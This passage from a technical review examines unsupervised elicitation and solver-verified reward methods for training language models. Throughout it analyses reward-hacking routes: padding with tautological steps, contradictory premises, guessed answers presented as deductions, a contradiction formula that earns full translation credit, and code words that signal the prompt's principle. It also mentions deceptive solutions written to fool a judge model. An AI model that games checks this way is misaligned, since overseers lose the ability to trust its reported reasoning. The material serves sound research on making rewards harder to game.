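These benchmarks have three advantages that a real application might lack: true and false claims are about equally common, every claim has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth. Canavan and colleagues removed each advantage in turn. As a substitute for ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, which needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also tested CCS and other probes. They did not test ICM itself or any form of fine-tuning, so their results bear on ICM only indirectly.

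They first added distracting features to GSM8K, where the model had to choose between one right and one wrong solution to each problem. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of the answers, picked at random, most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks lowered most scores by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The drop seems to grow with how salient the feature is to the model, as the poem experiment would suggest.

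In a test with news comments, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. Almost every method gave labels that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception, which is mildly encouraging for ICM because ICM also works through prompts. On the political statements mentioned earlier, however, bootstrapped prompting, like most methods, labeled statements by their political leaning instead of their accuracy. Combining many probes, in the hope that one had found the right concept, avoided this error in some versions but didn't help with the comments.

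The next test varied the balance of the training data, because someone who wants to detect malicious code will usually have many harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues used ten-command sequences, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained with gold labels on an easy, unrelated task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

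Imbalance doesn't always hurt CCS. On GSM8K, CCS worked as well with only incorrect solutions as with a balanced set, though it did much worse with only correct ones. The malware test had other difficulties too, since scores were already low with balanced data. Length was one distraction, and another may have been that a weaker model had written some of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

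The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no correct label. A good method should be confident about the arithmetic and undecided about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

where G is the set of truth scores for the GSM8K solutions and X is an equal mixture of those scores and the scores for the opinions. If the GSM8K scores are all +2 or −2 and the opinions all get 0, the result is 1. If the opinions are also scored +2 or −2 in equal numbers, it is 0.5. No method that worked without gold labels for these questions reached 0.6, including some that ranked the arithmetic well.

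*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary the team published in March 2026, reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. The labels were coherent, since anyone who knew the rule could predict each from the others. A developer who checked only the labels' confidence and consistency would have seen nothing wrong.

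### Coherence as a short description

Why should coherent labels be accurate at all? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, answer with an old principle, that among explanations that fit the data, the one with the shortest description is the safest bet. They define the coherence of a labelling π as

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_{n} \log_2 P\big(y_n \mid x_n,\ \text{labels } 1,\dots,n-1\big)$$

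This is the log-probability the model assigns to the whole set of labels when it predicts them one after another. Its negative is the number of bits needed to encode the labels using the model's predictions. Labels that follow a rule the model has learned take few bits, because each is easy to predict from those before it.

In one example, a model predicts which sauces a person uses. It gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four other combinations, in which the burger gets mustard or something else and the fries get ketchup or something else. For the burger alone, mustard is more probable than mayonnaise, at 0.35 against 0.3. For the pair, mayonnaise on both is the most probable choice and takes 1.74 bits to encode, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Considering the answers together can therefore correct a choice that seemed best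 in isolation.

ICM's score differs from this because it predicts each label from all the others, including later ones. Suppose the probability of mayonnaise on both falls to 0.01 and each of the other four combinations rises to about 0.25. Mayonnaise twice now takes 6.6 bits, so the other combinations score better on coherence. But someone who puts mayonnaise on fries still always puts it on burgers, and vice versa, so each choice predicts the other perfectly and mutual predictability is at its maximum of zero. Mustard and ketchup predict each other with a probability of only 0.5. ICM's score would therefore be highest for the combination with a 1% chance of being right. Similarly, the claims in a conspiracy theory support one another although the whole is improbable. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have long worried about such circular support between beliefs.

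Their main theorem concerns a learner that has N gold-labelled examples and chooses the labelling that maximises

$$\text{accuracy on the } N \text{ examples} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where P(π) is the probability of the labelling under some prior and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The second term penalises labellings with long descriptions. The theorem gives a lower bound on the learner's accuracy, and this bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest prior available.

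The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The order in which the model sees the labels must not affect their total probability, which holds only approximately for language models. Also, log₂(1/δ) must be much larger than the number of bits in the labelling. Suppose the labels for 1,000 questions take 500 bits. Then log₂(1/δ) must be far above 500, and the lower bound stays below zero until N is more than twice log₂(1/δ). The guarantee is therefore informative only with well over 1,000 gold labels for 1,000 questions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and that they have not compared it with other ways of penalising complexity.

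ICM uses no gold labels for the task, so it falls outside the theorem. To cover such methods, Qiu and colleagues treat the model's training data as the labelled examples. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone is then equivalent to optimising the learner's objective, provided the number of unlabelled questions is well chosen. Their argument relies on two approximations they have not proved: that training loss grows roughly in line with the number of errors, and that averages over questions stabilise as the number of questions increases.

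Even then, the result depends on the model. Qiu and colleagues require the true answers to be more coherent under the model's prior than a typical set of answers drawn from that prior. If a false belief fits better with the rest of what the model has learned, the search can settle on it. They expect this to be rare because most falsehoods conflict with something in the training data, but the political labels in the stress test suggest that it may not be rare where the training data lean one way.

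Qiu and colleagues' experiments are small, and they call them preliminary. In the most promising one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to sets of related mathematics problems, and deceptive ones designed to be wrong but convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it was given them one at a time. When they instead measured how much more probable the solutions in a set became when the judge was given them together, the honest ones scored higher. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, so a model that had learned to deceive in training might be harder to catch.

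In another experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly rewrote its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through, so the search went past its best point, as ICM did on Alpaca. Accuracy on 200 separate problems also rose, from about 30% to 40%.

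Qiu and colleagues also applied the procedure to 16 open-ended questions, 12 about science and four from people in distress. After 2,048 rounds, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the science questions in the style of the emotional ones. It described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this example because the effect was unusually clear, and two other trials were less consistent. The answers had become more alike, but the objective did not favour a style suited to biology questions.

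## Rewarding reasoning steps that a solver can verify

A set of labels can be coherent and still wrong, and a model that judges its own labels may never detect the error. A logic solver provides a more independent check because it can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises without relying on the model's judgment. This property, validity, is one of four that readers might want from a written solution. Soundness also requires true premises. Correctness concerns only the final answer. Faithfulness means that the written reasoning is how the model reached its answer. The table gives four imaginary responses to the question "What is the capital of Turkey?"

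| Written reasoning | Where the answer came from | Valid | Sound | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's largest city is its capital. Istanbul is Turkey's largest city. So it is Istanbul. | A hint in the prompt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Istanbul is not the capital. Ankara is not Istanbul. So it is Ankara. | Memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| Istanbul has the most famous mosques. So it is Istanbul. | That association | No | No | No | Yes |
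| The city where Turkey's parliament sits is its capital. That city is Ankara. So it is Ankara. | A hint in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A sound argument is always valid and its conclusion is always true, but that conclusion may not be enough to answer the question. For example, a model could soundly prove that the capital of Turkey is not Istanbul and then incorrectly answer Izmir.

A solver would reject the arguments from famous mosques and from Ankara not being Istanbul. It would accept the argument about the largest city, even though the premise is false, because it can't check whether the premise is true. It also can't detect that a model copied a hint.

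### Searching for a counterexample

To check an argument, a program first splits it into single inferences, each with its own premises and conclusion. A language model or parser then translates these into logical formulas, a step called autoformalization. Finally, a solver such as Microsoft's Z3 looks for a counterexample, a situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false.

Take the argument "Every engineer has access; Alex is an engineer; so Alex has access." The solver receives the two premises and the negation of the conclusion:

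$$\forall x\,(\text{Engineer}(x) \rightarrow \text{Access}(x)), \quad \text{Engineer}(\text{Alex}), \quad \neg\text{Access}(\text{Alex})$$

Applied to Alex, the first formula becomes "if Alex is an engineer, Alex has access". Together with the second formula, this gives Access(Alex), which contradicts the third. The three formulas cannot all be true, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the argument is valid.

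*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao et al., 2026) contrasts this with a model that reasons from "every manager has access" and "Alex is not a manager" to "Alex lacks access". The solver checks the two premises together with the negated conclusion, that Alex does have access. All three can be true at once, for example if Alex is an engineer and engineers have access too. The solver therefore returns "satisfiable", which means the argument is invalid.

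A solver sometimes runs out of time or returns "unknown" instead of giving a definite result, because no procedure can settle every question in first-order logic, the language of these formulas. This seldom matters for short puzzles. When Zhang, Mao and colleagues repeated 31,588 checks with a second solver, the two solvers agreed on all 30,934 that produced a definite result. The other 654 failed before reaching a solver, mostly because a program could not read the formula. Errors are much more likely to arise when the reasoning is translated into formulas than when the solver checks them.

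### Training on checked steps

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, first measured how often a model trained with answer-only rewards reaches correct answers through invalid reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 puzzles from ProverQA, a synthetic dataset that gives every premise both in English and as a formula. On hard puzzles, training raised the share of correct answers from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share with both a correct answer and valid reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. About three-quarters of the trained model's correct answers therefore relied on invalid reasoning. In one, the model established that a man named Alvaro faced adversity and either stayed motivated or pursued his goals. It then concluded that he overcame the challenge, which is plausible but doesn't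 follow from the premises.

They first tried to fix this by having the model write full proofs for Lean, a proof checker. Only 13.8% of responses to hard puzzles earned the maximum reward, and the proofs that passed were typically a single call to an automatic search command, with little resemblance to the model's reasoning. Their less demanding alternative, PRoSFI, has the model reason in English and then write a list of steps. Each step has an identifier, a conclusion in logical notation, the rule used, and fewer than five premises or earlier steps that it relies on. For the engineer argument, one step would give Access(Alex) as the conclusion and cite the two premises. A solver or prover then checks each step separately.

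The response gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is correct but a step fails, 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is right, and 0 otherwise. PRoSFI therefore uses gold answers, and it also uses the dataset's own formulas for the premises, but it doesn't need people to grade the steps.

With this reward, 93.0% of answers to hard puzzles were correct and 76.1% also had valid reasoning. On knights-and-knaves puzzles with eight characters, 80.9% of responses had valid reasoning, compared with 47.9% after answer-only training. A language model judged the validity of the English reasoning. When the researchers checked ten responses from each model by hand, they found invalid deductions in eight from the answer-only model and five from the PRoSFI model. The samples are tiny, but finding errors in half of the PRoSFI responses is a reason to treat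 the 76.1% figure with caution. The sample prompts suggest that only the PRoSFI model was given the premises as formulas, which may explain some of the gap between the two models.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang point out that a full reward doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because the list of steps may leave out part of the English argument. The solver doesn't check the English argument. A model could guess the answer, construct a valid list of steps to support it, and get the full reward.

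Zhang, Mao and colleagues' PROOF-R1 uses a similar list but scores each step separately. A conclusion can support later steps only after the solver has accepted it. A malformed step scores 0, and a well-formed step that doesn't follow scores 0.1. A step that follows but names the wrong rule or makes no progress scores 0.3, and a step that passes every check scores 1. The program also works backwards from the final answer through the premises that each step cites. Only steps on which the answer depends share the credit or blame for it, so the model gets no credit for an irrelevant side argument when the answer is correct. This last part needs gold answers, and the premises again come with formulas.

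On hard ProverQA puzzles, PROOF-R1 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 44.9%, compared with 40.0% for the best competing method. This figure isn't comparable with PRoSFI's 93.0% because the two papers used different data splits and amounts of training. Training mostly improved how well this model's steps matched their stated rules. Across all difficulty levels, the share of steps that followed from their cited premises rose only from 67.6% to 70.2%, while the share that also applied the named rule correctly rose from 18.9% to 41.2%.

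The evidence that checking the steps matters is clearer for the stronger Qwen3-8B. Adding step scores to its training raised the share of correct answers on hard puzzles from 90.3% to 92.6% and the share of valid steps from 82.5% to 93.6%. On FOLIO, a set of puzzles written by people, PROOF-R1 raised the share of valid steps from 64.5% to 82.6%, while accuracy rose by only two points.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues also prove that if every step behind the answer passes the solver's check, the original premises entail the answer. The proof is by induction, since the first step uses only premises and each later step uses premises or conclusions already proved. It assumes that the formulas match the English, that the premises don't contradict one another, that no step depends on a later one, and that the software works. The guarantee covers only the list of steps, and PROOF-R1 applies its rewards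 only to the words in that list, so the free-form reasoning before it improves only indirectly.

### Valid steps that make no progress

If every valid step earns a reward, the easiest strategy is to write trivial ones. For example, "Alex has access or Alex does not have access" is a tautology that follows from any premise, and "Alex is an engineer" follows from the premise that Alex is an engineer. PROOF-R1 therefore caps the score for tautologies, repeated conclusions and restatements of a cited premise at 0.3. It also subtracts a baseline of at least 0.3, so these steps can't get a positive advantage from the solver's score.

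Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, go further and reward progress directly. Their system, SPRING, works on puzzles such as one with three houses, where each house has a different person, pet and drink. The clues include these facts: Bob lives where tea is served, the person in house 2 drinks tea, Carol owns the fish, and Bob does not drink coffee.

Let D be the general rules of the puzzle, C its clues, P the earlier steps that caused no contradiction, and z the new step. The definitions are as follows:

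| Type of step | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | D ∪ C ∪ {z} is satisfiable and D ∪ C ∪ {¬z} is not | Bob lives in house 2 |
| Tautological | D ∪ {¬z} is unsatisfiable | Alice lives in house 1, 2 or 3 |
| Novel | z is valid, not tautological and not equivalent to any clue, and D ∪ P ∪ {¬z} is satisfiable | Bob lives in house 2, if no earlier step implies it |
| Contradictory | D ∪ C ∪ P ∪ {z} is unsatisfiable | Bob drinks coffee |

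The novelty test leaves out the clues because they imply every valid step, so no step would count as new if they were included. Once the model has written that Bob lives in house 2, "Alice does not live in house 2" is still valid but no longer novel, because only one person lives in each house.

The reward combines these results with the gold answer:

$$R = 0.15\,r_{\text{parsed}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.60\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + (0.5 + 0.5\,r_{\text{accuracy}})\,r_{\text{proc}}$$

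$$r_{\text{proc}} = 0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistency}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contra}}$$

Here r_parsed rewards readable formulas, r_format rewards the right layout, r_consistency rewards steps compatible with the final answer, and r_contra measures contradictions. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a well-formatted correct answer gets 0.85 even when its steps earn nothing, and up to 1.55 with perfect steps. A wrong answer gets at most 0.60, so good steps never fully make up for a wrong answer.

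The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved completely on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of this kind. The answer-only column gives results for the better of two prompt formats.

| Model | Answer-only reward | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

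Without the novelty term, the solver's feedback hurt three of the four models overall. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 35 steps on the puzzles it solved, compared with 22 under the full reward. On knights-and-knaves puzzles, however, the reward without novelty beat answer-only training for all four models, so the effect of this reward depends on the task.

These definitions still leave a model some easy ways to score. "Bob does not drink coffee and Carol owns the fish" joins two clues and is equivalent to neither, so it can count as novel. SPRING also tests each step against all the clues, without checking which ones the model used. If a model guessed the entire solution and wrote it as its first step, the guess would count as a valid and novel deduction. PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 make this harder by requiring each step to cite a few specific premises.

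### Premises that prove too much

Contradictory premises entail every conclusion. If the premises state both that Alex has access and that Alex doesn't, no situation makes them all true, so no conclusion can have a counterexample. The solver would therefore accept any conclusion, even "Alex is the chief executive." A model that writes its own premises could make every later step valid by introducing a contradiction.

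SPRING is vulnerable to this problem because the policy translates the clues itself. The solver first checks that the translated puzzle is satisfiable and has only one solution. If the puzzle fails either test, the response gets no reward for its steps. For a step to count as valid, z must also be compatible with the rules and clues. PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 avoid the problem by starting from premises that the dataset supplies, although contradictory premises in the dataset would defeat the check.

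Added assumptions are harder to control. Ordinary reasoning leaves a lot unsaid, so a checker that allowed no added assumptions would reject many good arguments. For example, "Alex is Sam's father, so Alex is Sam's parent" needs the assumption that fathers are parents. But a model could make any step valid by adding the assumption "if these premises are true, then my conclusion is true".

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, make the model state such assumptions openly. Each step consists of the premises it uses, any background knowledge it adds and its conclusion. The step's score is

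$$\lambda R_{\text{fidelity}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{verify}}$$

R_fidelity is 1 if the assertions come from the original premises and not from the question, any added common knowledge is acceptable, and everything is jointly satisfiable, and 0 otherwise. R_verify is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or the formulas remain unreadable after several attempts, and a value between 0 and 1 if the solver can't decide. A valid step with an unacceptable assumption still gets 1 − λ, so the threshold for accepting a step has to be above 1 − λ.

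A solver can test whether assumptions are compatible but not whether they are reasonable, so LogicTrack leaves that decision to a judge, and the check is only partly formal. LogicTrack uses the score to guide a search rather than as a reinforcement learning reward. When a step scores below the threshold, the model goes back and writes another. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples that included the rejected steps and their corrections.

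The search doesn't need gold answers. Averaged over eight benchmarks, it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 70.7% to 78.5%. It also raised the share of responses that had a correct answer and every step verified, from 21.5% to 46.6%. On LogiQA, a multiple-choice reasoning test, the share of unverified steps fell from 46.3% to 16.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 61.9% to 54.6%. Replacing steps until the solver accepts them can evidently lead a model away from the right answer.

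Hu and colleagues contrast their method with two earlier ones, LogicReward and VeriCoT, which check reasoning steps only after the model has finished its response. Both use the verified responses as data for fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Checking afterwards is simpler, but by then an early mistake can have spoiled every step that builds on it.

### Translations that change the meaning

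A solver checks the formula it receives, which may not mean the same as the sentence. Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *A First-Order Logic–Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF*, provide an accidental example. They translate "All men are mortal" as

$$\forall x\,(\text{Mortal}(x) \rightarrow \text{Person}(x))$$

This means that everything mortal is a person, so it rules out mortal dogs. The arrow should point the other way. They then infer that an alien who is not a person is not mortal. A solver would accept this inference because it follows from the reversed formula, but it doesn't follow from the English sentence. It is the same mistake as concluding that Alex lacks access because Alex is not a manager.

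Most translation errors are less obvious. "You may have cake or ice cream" could allow both or only one, and "Everyone didn't leave" could mean that some people stayed or that nobody left. Zhang, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks mostly lack ambiguity, unstated background knowledge and meanings that depend on context. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a medical or legal argument.

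In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) reward accurate translation directly. They train a model to write programs for symbolic solvers, using puzzles that other researchers made by generating a formula and having a language model turn it into a story. The original formula serves as a gold label for the translation. Z3 checks whether it is logically equivalent to the model's formula by testing whether

$$(F_{\text{pred}} \land \neg F_{\text{truth}}) \lor (\neg F_{\text{pred}} \land F_{\text{truth}})$$

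is unsatisfiable, meaning that no situation makes one formula true and the other false. An equivalent formula earns 1 point and a correct final answer earns another. There is 0.1 for the answer format and 0.1 for code that runs with the required solver. A wrong answer costs slightly more than 1 point, and "I don't know" scores 0, to discourage guessing.

SAT-RL therefore uses both gold answers and gold formulas. The equivalence test can also reward a wrong translation. In each puzzle, the model must decide whether all the constraints can hold together, and when they can't, the gold formula is a contradiction. All contradictions are logically equivalent, so "A and not A" would earn the full point for translation. If half the puzzles were unsatisfiable, a policy that always wrote this and answered "no" would average about 0.7. A policy that tried to translate the puzzle, made mistakes and answered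 that it didn't know would get 0.2. Comparing the constraints one by one would prevent this.

Gold formulas exist here only because each formula came before its story. For a question that a person writes in ordinary language, someone would have to supply the formula. SPRING doesn't need gold formulas for the clues, but its errors suggest that without them the solver's check misses some mistakes. The 4-billion-parameter model failed on 184 of 700 test puzzles, and in 84 of those failures its output still passed the solver's consistency check. In one example, it gave two people the same style of house and the same flowers, although each style and flower could appear only once.

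### A vote proposes and a proof decides

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the only reinforcement learning system described here that uses neither gold answers nor gold formulas. The policy chooses a candidate answer by majority vote over eight rollouts. A separate pipeline translates the problem and the candidate answer, but not the reasoning behind it, into Lean and searches for a proof. If it finds one, every rollout with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

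A failed search doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because the translation or the search may be at fault. Giving every rollout 0 would teach the model nothing, and rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the problems of plain voting. JURY-RL instead moves the reward to the other answers. Let α be the majority's share of the rollouts. For each rollout i outside the majority, let zᵢ be the share of the other non-majority rollouts that agree with it, and let z̄ be the average of these shares. With c = 0.01, the rewards are

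$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is in the majority} \\ \alpha(z_i - \bar{z}) + c\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example with eight rollouts and a correct answer of 15, suppose the search for a proof of 12 fails, as it should:

| Answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote advantage | JURY-RL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 4 | +1.00 | −0.02 |
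| 15 (correct) | 3 | −1.00 | +0.84 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −1.00 | −2.42 |

The correct answer now gains only because it came second in the vote. If 12 were correct and the pipeline had failed to prove it, the rewards would be the same and the policy would learn to prefer a wrong answer. Chen, Fu and colleagues say the fallback penalises the unverified majority, but the penalty here is almost zero.

On the training problems, the pipeline verified 88.0% of the correct answers it received, and 84.5% of the answers it verified were correct. The rest were wrong even though Lean had accepted a proof for each. The researchers attribute these errors to translation and the related consistency checks, meaning that Lean had checked a proof of a different statement from the one the problem asked about. A language model acting as judge accepted more of the correct answers (96.1%), but only 75.9% of the answers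 it accepted were correct.

After JURY-RL training on 7,500 MATH problems without their answers, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9% over nine benchmarks, the same as with gold labels and 2.5 points more than with majority voting. Scores on some benchmarks differed. On AIME 2024, for example, JURY-RL reached 13.8% and gold-label training 18.3%. With two smaller models, JURY-RL's average was also within half a point of the gold-label result.

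One comparison in the JURY-RL paper makes these small leads less convincing. It includes a version that rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, which by the paper's formula is the same as plain majority voting. Yet with Qwen2.5-7B this version averaged 34.2%, while the majority-vote baseline averaged 41.4%. Unless the settings differed in some other way, two runs with the same reward finished seven points apart, almost three times JURY-RL's lead over majority voting. One of the runs may have collapsed.

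The systems differ in how much they depend on labels from outside the model:

| System | What the solver or prover checks | Source of the formulas | Gold answers? | Gold formulas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRoSFI | Each step | Dataset for premises, policy for steps | Yes | Yes |
| PROOF-R1 | Each step | Dataset for premises, policy for steps | Yes | Yes |
| SPRING | Each step | Policy | Yes | No |
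| SAT-RL | The translated problem | Policy | Yes | Yes |
| LogicTrack (search only) | Each step | Formalization model | No | No |
| JURY-RL | The majority answer | Separate pipeline | No | No |

The best evidence for better reasoning comes from PRoSFI and PROOF-R1, which have gold answers and ready-made formulas for the premises. JURY-RL needs neither, but it doesn't check the policy's reasoning.

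### Logic in place of a preference model

The researchers tested all of these systems on questions with a definite answer, mostly puzzles or mathematics. Jiang and Zhu propose using logic for human preferences as well, by replacing the learned reward model of RLHF with a score for how closely a response's logical form matches that of the response people preferred.

A translation model converts both responses into first-order logic. The program treats terms as the same if the cosine similarity of their vector representations is above 0.6. Where a term has several matches, it tries the possible pairings and keeps the one with the highest score for logical equivalence. Training combines this reward with a supervised term that makes the preferred response more likely. The method needs no reward model but still relies on human feedback, because every score depends on a response that people have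 chosen. It compares the content of the two responses without checking whether either contains a valid argument.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 30,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used only those where the two judgements favoured the same response. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared each trained model with the untrained one:

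| Training | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.0% | 2.4% | 96.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 28.7% | 54.0% | 17.4% |
| Logic-similarity reward | 22.8% | 52.1% | 25.1% |

The model trained on logical similarity lost slightly more often than it won, so there is no sign that the reward improved it. Jiang and Zhu emphasise that it did far better than supervised fine-tuning. They attribute fine-tuning's poor result to the dataset's short responses, which taught the model to write less than the judge favoured. Direct preference optimisation, which also needs no separate reward model, did better with the same data.

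The average reward during training was only 0.17 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Good answers to an open question can differ in content as well as wording, so a helpful response may have little in common with the reference. Words with opposite meanings, such as "safe" and "dangerous", often have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, so the program might also treat them as matching terms.

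Even a perfect translation would leave out much of what people care about in a response. "I'm sorry, but the results show that the tumour has grown" and "Bad news, it's bigger" could have the same formula, but a patient would find the first kinder. Valid reasoning can also be harmful. The argument "Anyone with the administrator's password can delete the backups. This program reveals the password. So anyone who runs it can delete the backups" may be sound, but an assistant still should not give the program to an intruder.

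Values can enter a proof only as premises. The premise "this drug shortens the illness by two days" does not imply that a patient should or shouldn't take it, unless another premise states how to weigh two days of illness against the side effects. A solver could help apply a rule that people have already written. If a company forbids its assistant to give a customer's address to third parties, and a third party asks for one, the solver can confirm that the assistant must refuse. If the rule instead forbids helping with anything harmful, someone has to decide whether the request is harmful before the solver can check the answer.

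## Rewarding information shared with principles, texts or other models

A solver can apply a written rule only after someone has turned it into formulas, which is not feasible for a principle such as "be tactful". Information theory offers a cruder test, based on the idea that if a model follows the principles in its prompt, a reader should be able to identify those principles from its responses alone.

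### Mutual information and its lower bound

For a prompt x, the mutual information between a response Y and a principle C is

$$I(Y;C\,|\,x) = \sum_{y,c} p(y,c|x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y,c|x)}{p(y|x)\,p(c|x)}$$

It is zero when the response doesn't depend on the principle. The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a language model. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, instead maximise a contrastive lower bound. For K principles c₁ to c_K, with a response yⱼ written under each, it is

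$$I(Y;C\,|\,x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log_2 \frac{\pi(y_j|x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(y_j|x,c_k)}\right]$$

The fraction is a response's probability under its own principle divided by its average probability under all K principles. With two principles, a response ten times as probable under its own principle as under the other contributes log₂(10/5.5), or 0.86 bits, while one equally probable under both contributes nothing. The bound cannot exceed log₂ K, which is 1 bit for two principles.

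### Training responses to reveal their principles

Fränken and colleagues call their method SAMI. It has five steps:

1. A language model writes some principles and their opposites. For dialogue, these combine into four "constitutions": helpful and harmless, helpful only, harmless only, and neither.
2. For each query, the program picks two constitutions, and the model in training writes a response under each.
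3. The program calculates the log-probability of both responses under both constitutions, which gives a table of four numbers.
4. An update raises the two numbers that match a response with its own constitution, relative to the two mismatches.
5. The updated model writes new responses, and training starts again from the original model using those.

The update combines the bound above with a second comparison, between the two responses under the same constitution. This comparison relies on both responses being equally probable overall. A long response is normally far less probable than a short one, so the second comparison isn't guaranteed to give a lower bound when lengths differ.

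The models were Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3 70B. GPT-4 judged which of two responses followed the desired principles better, on 250 queries per task. The table gives win rates in percent after three rounds, corrected for length on the dialogue tasks.

| Trained model | Task | Writer of the principles | Against its own base model | Against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Helpful dialogue | Claude 3 Opus | 66 | 54 |
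| Mistral-7B | Harmless dialogue | Claude 3 Opus | 77 | 57 |
| Mistral-7B | Summaries | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | Summaries | Claude 3 Opus | 70 | 44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Summaries | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63 | 65 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Summaries | Claude 3 Opus | 62 | 68 |

SAMI clearly improves on the base models. The comparison with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had ordinary instruction training, is weaker evidence than Fränken and colleagues suggest. With 250 queries, the standard error is about three points, so a 54% win rate could be chance. On summaries, the SAMI-trained Mistral-7B lost to the instruct model. Mixtral was already slightly ahead of Mistral-7B-Instruct before SAMI training.

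A weak model's principles worked about as well as a strong model's. In a third experiment, Llama-3 70B trained on 15 summarisation principles, including "talk like a pirate". It beat its base model 60% of the time on these principles and 63% of the time on five it had not trained on. When it reasoned about the principles first, the rates were 68% and 67%.

### Two principles and one bit

Suppose the only principles are "be concise" and "be lengthy", each equally likely. Before reading the model's summary, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which principle the model was given.

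| Policy | Output under "be concise" | Output under "be lengthy" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Short summary | Long summary | 1 bit |
| Does the opposite | Long summary | Short summary | 1 bit |
| Writes a code word | "Certainly", then a medium summary | "Of course", then the same summary | 1 bit |
| Ignores the principle | Medium summary | The same summary | 0 bits |

An observer who knows the policy can identify the principle perfectly in each of the first three cases. The estimator doesn't separate these cases either, because it uses only the record of which constitution was in the prompt and the policy's own probabilities, and the policy can decode any code it uses to signal the principle.

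The starting model protects SAMI against reversal. Suppose the base model writes a short summary 60% of the time when asked to be concise and 40% of the time when asked to be lengthy. The mutual information is only 0.03 bits, but it rises if the 60% moves towards 100%, and it would have to fall to zero before the model could learn the opposite. If the base model misunderstands a principle and starts at 40% and 60% instead, the same training makes it disobey more reliably. Fränken and colleagues state that there must be at least a weak initial connection between the principles and the right behaviour.

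The starting data give less protection against code words. The responses are fixed within a round, so the model can't invent a code, but training can make it use phrases that reveal the principle more often if the responses already contain them. Some published examples include such phrases. When asked for a pumpkin pie recipe, the trained model offers "a detailed and insightful recipe", which repeats the wording of the helpfulness principle, and then gives much the same recipe as the base model. Another response declines a request "as per the constitution". The gain on unseen principles is evidence that the model didn't just learn a private code for particular principles. But a habit of repeating the principle's words would also carry over to new principles, and GPT-4 might well reward it.

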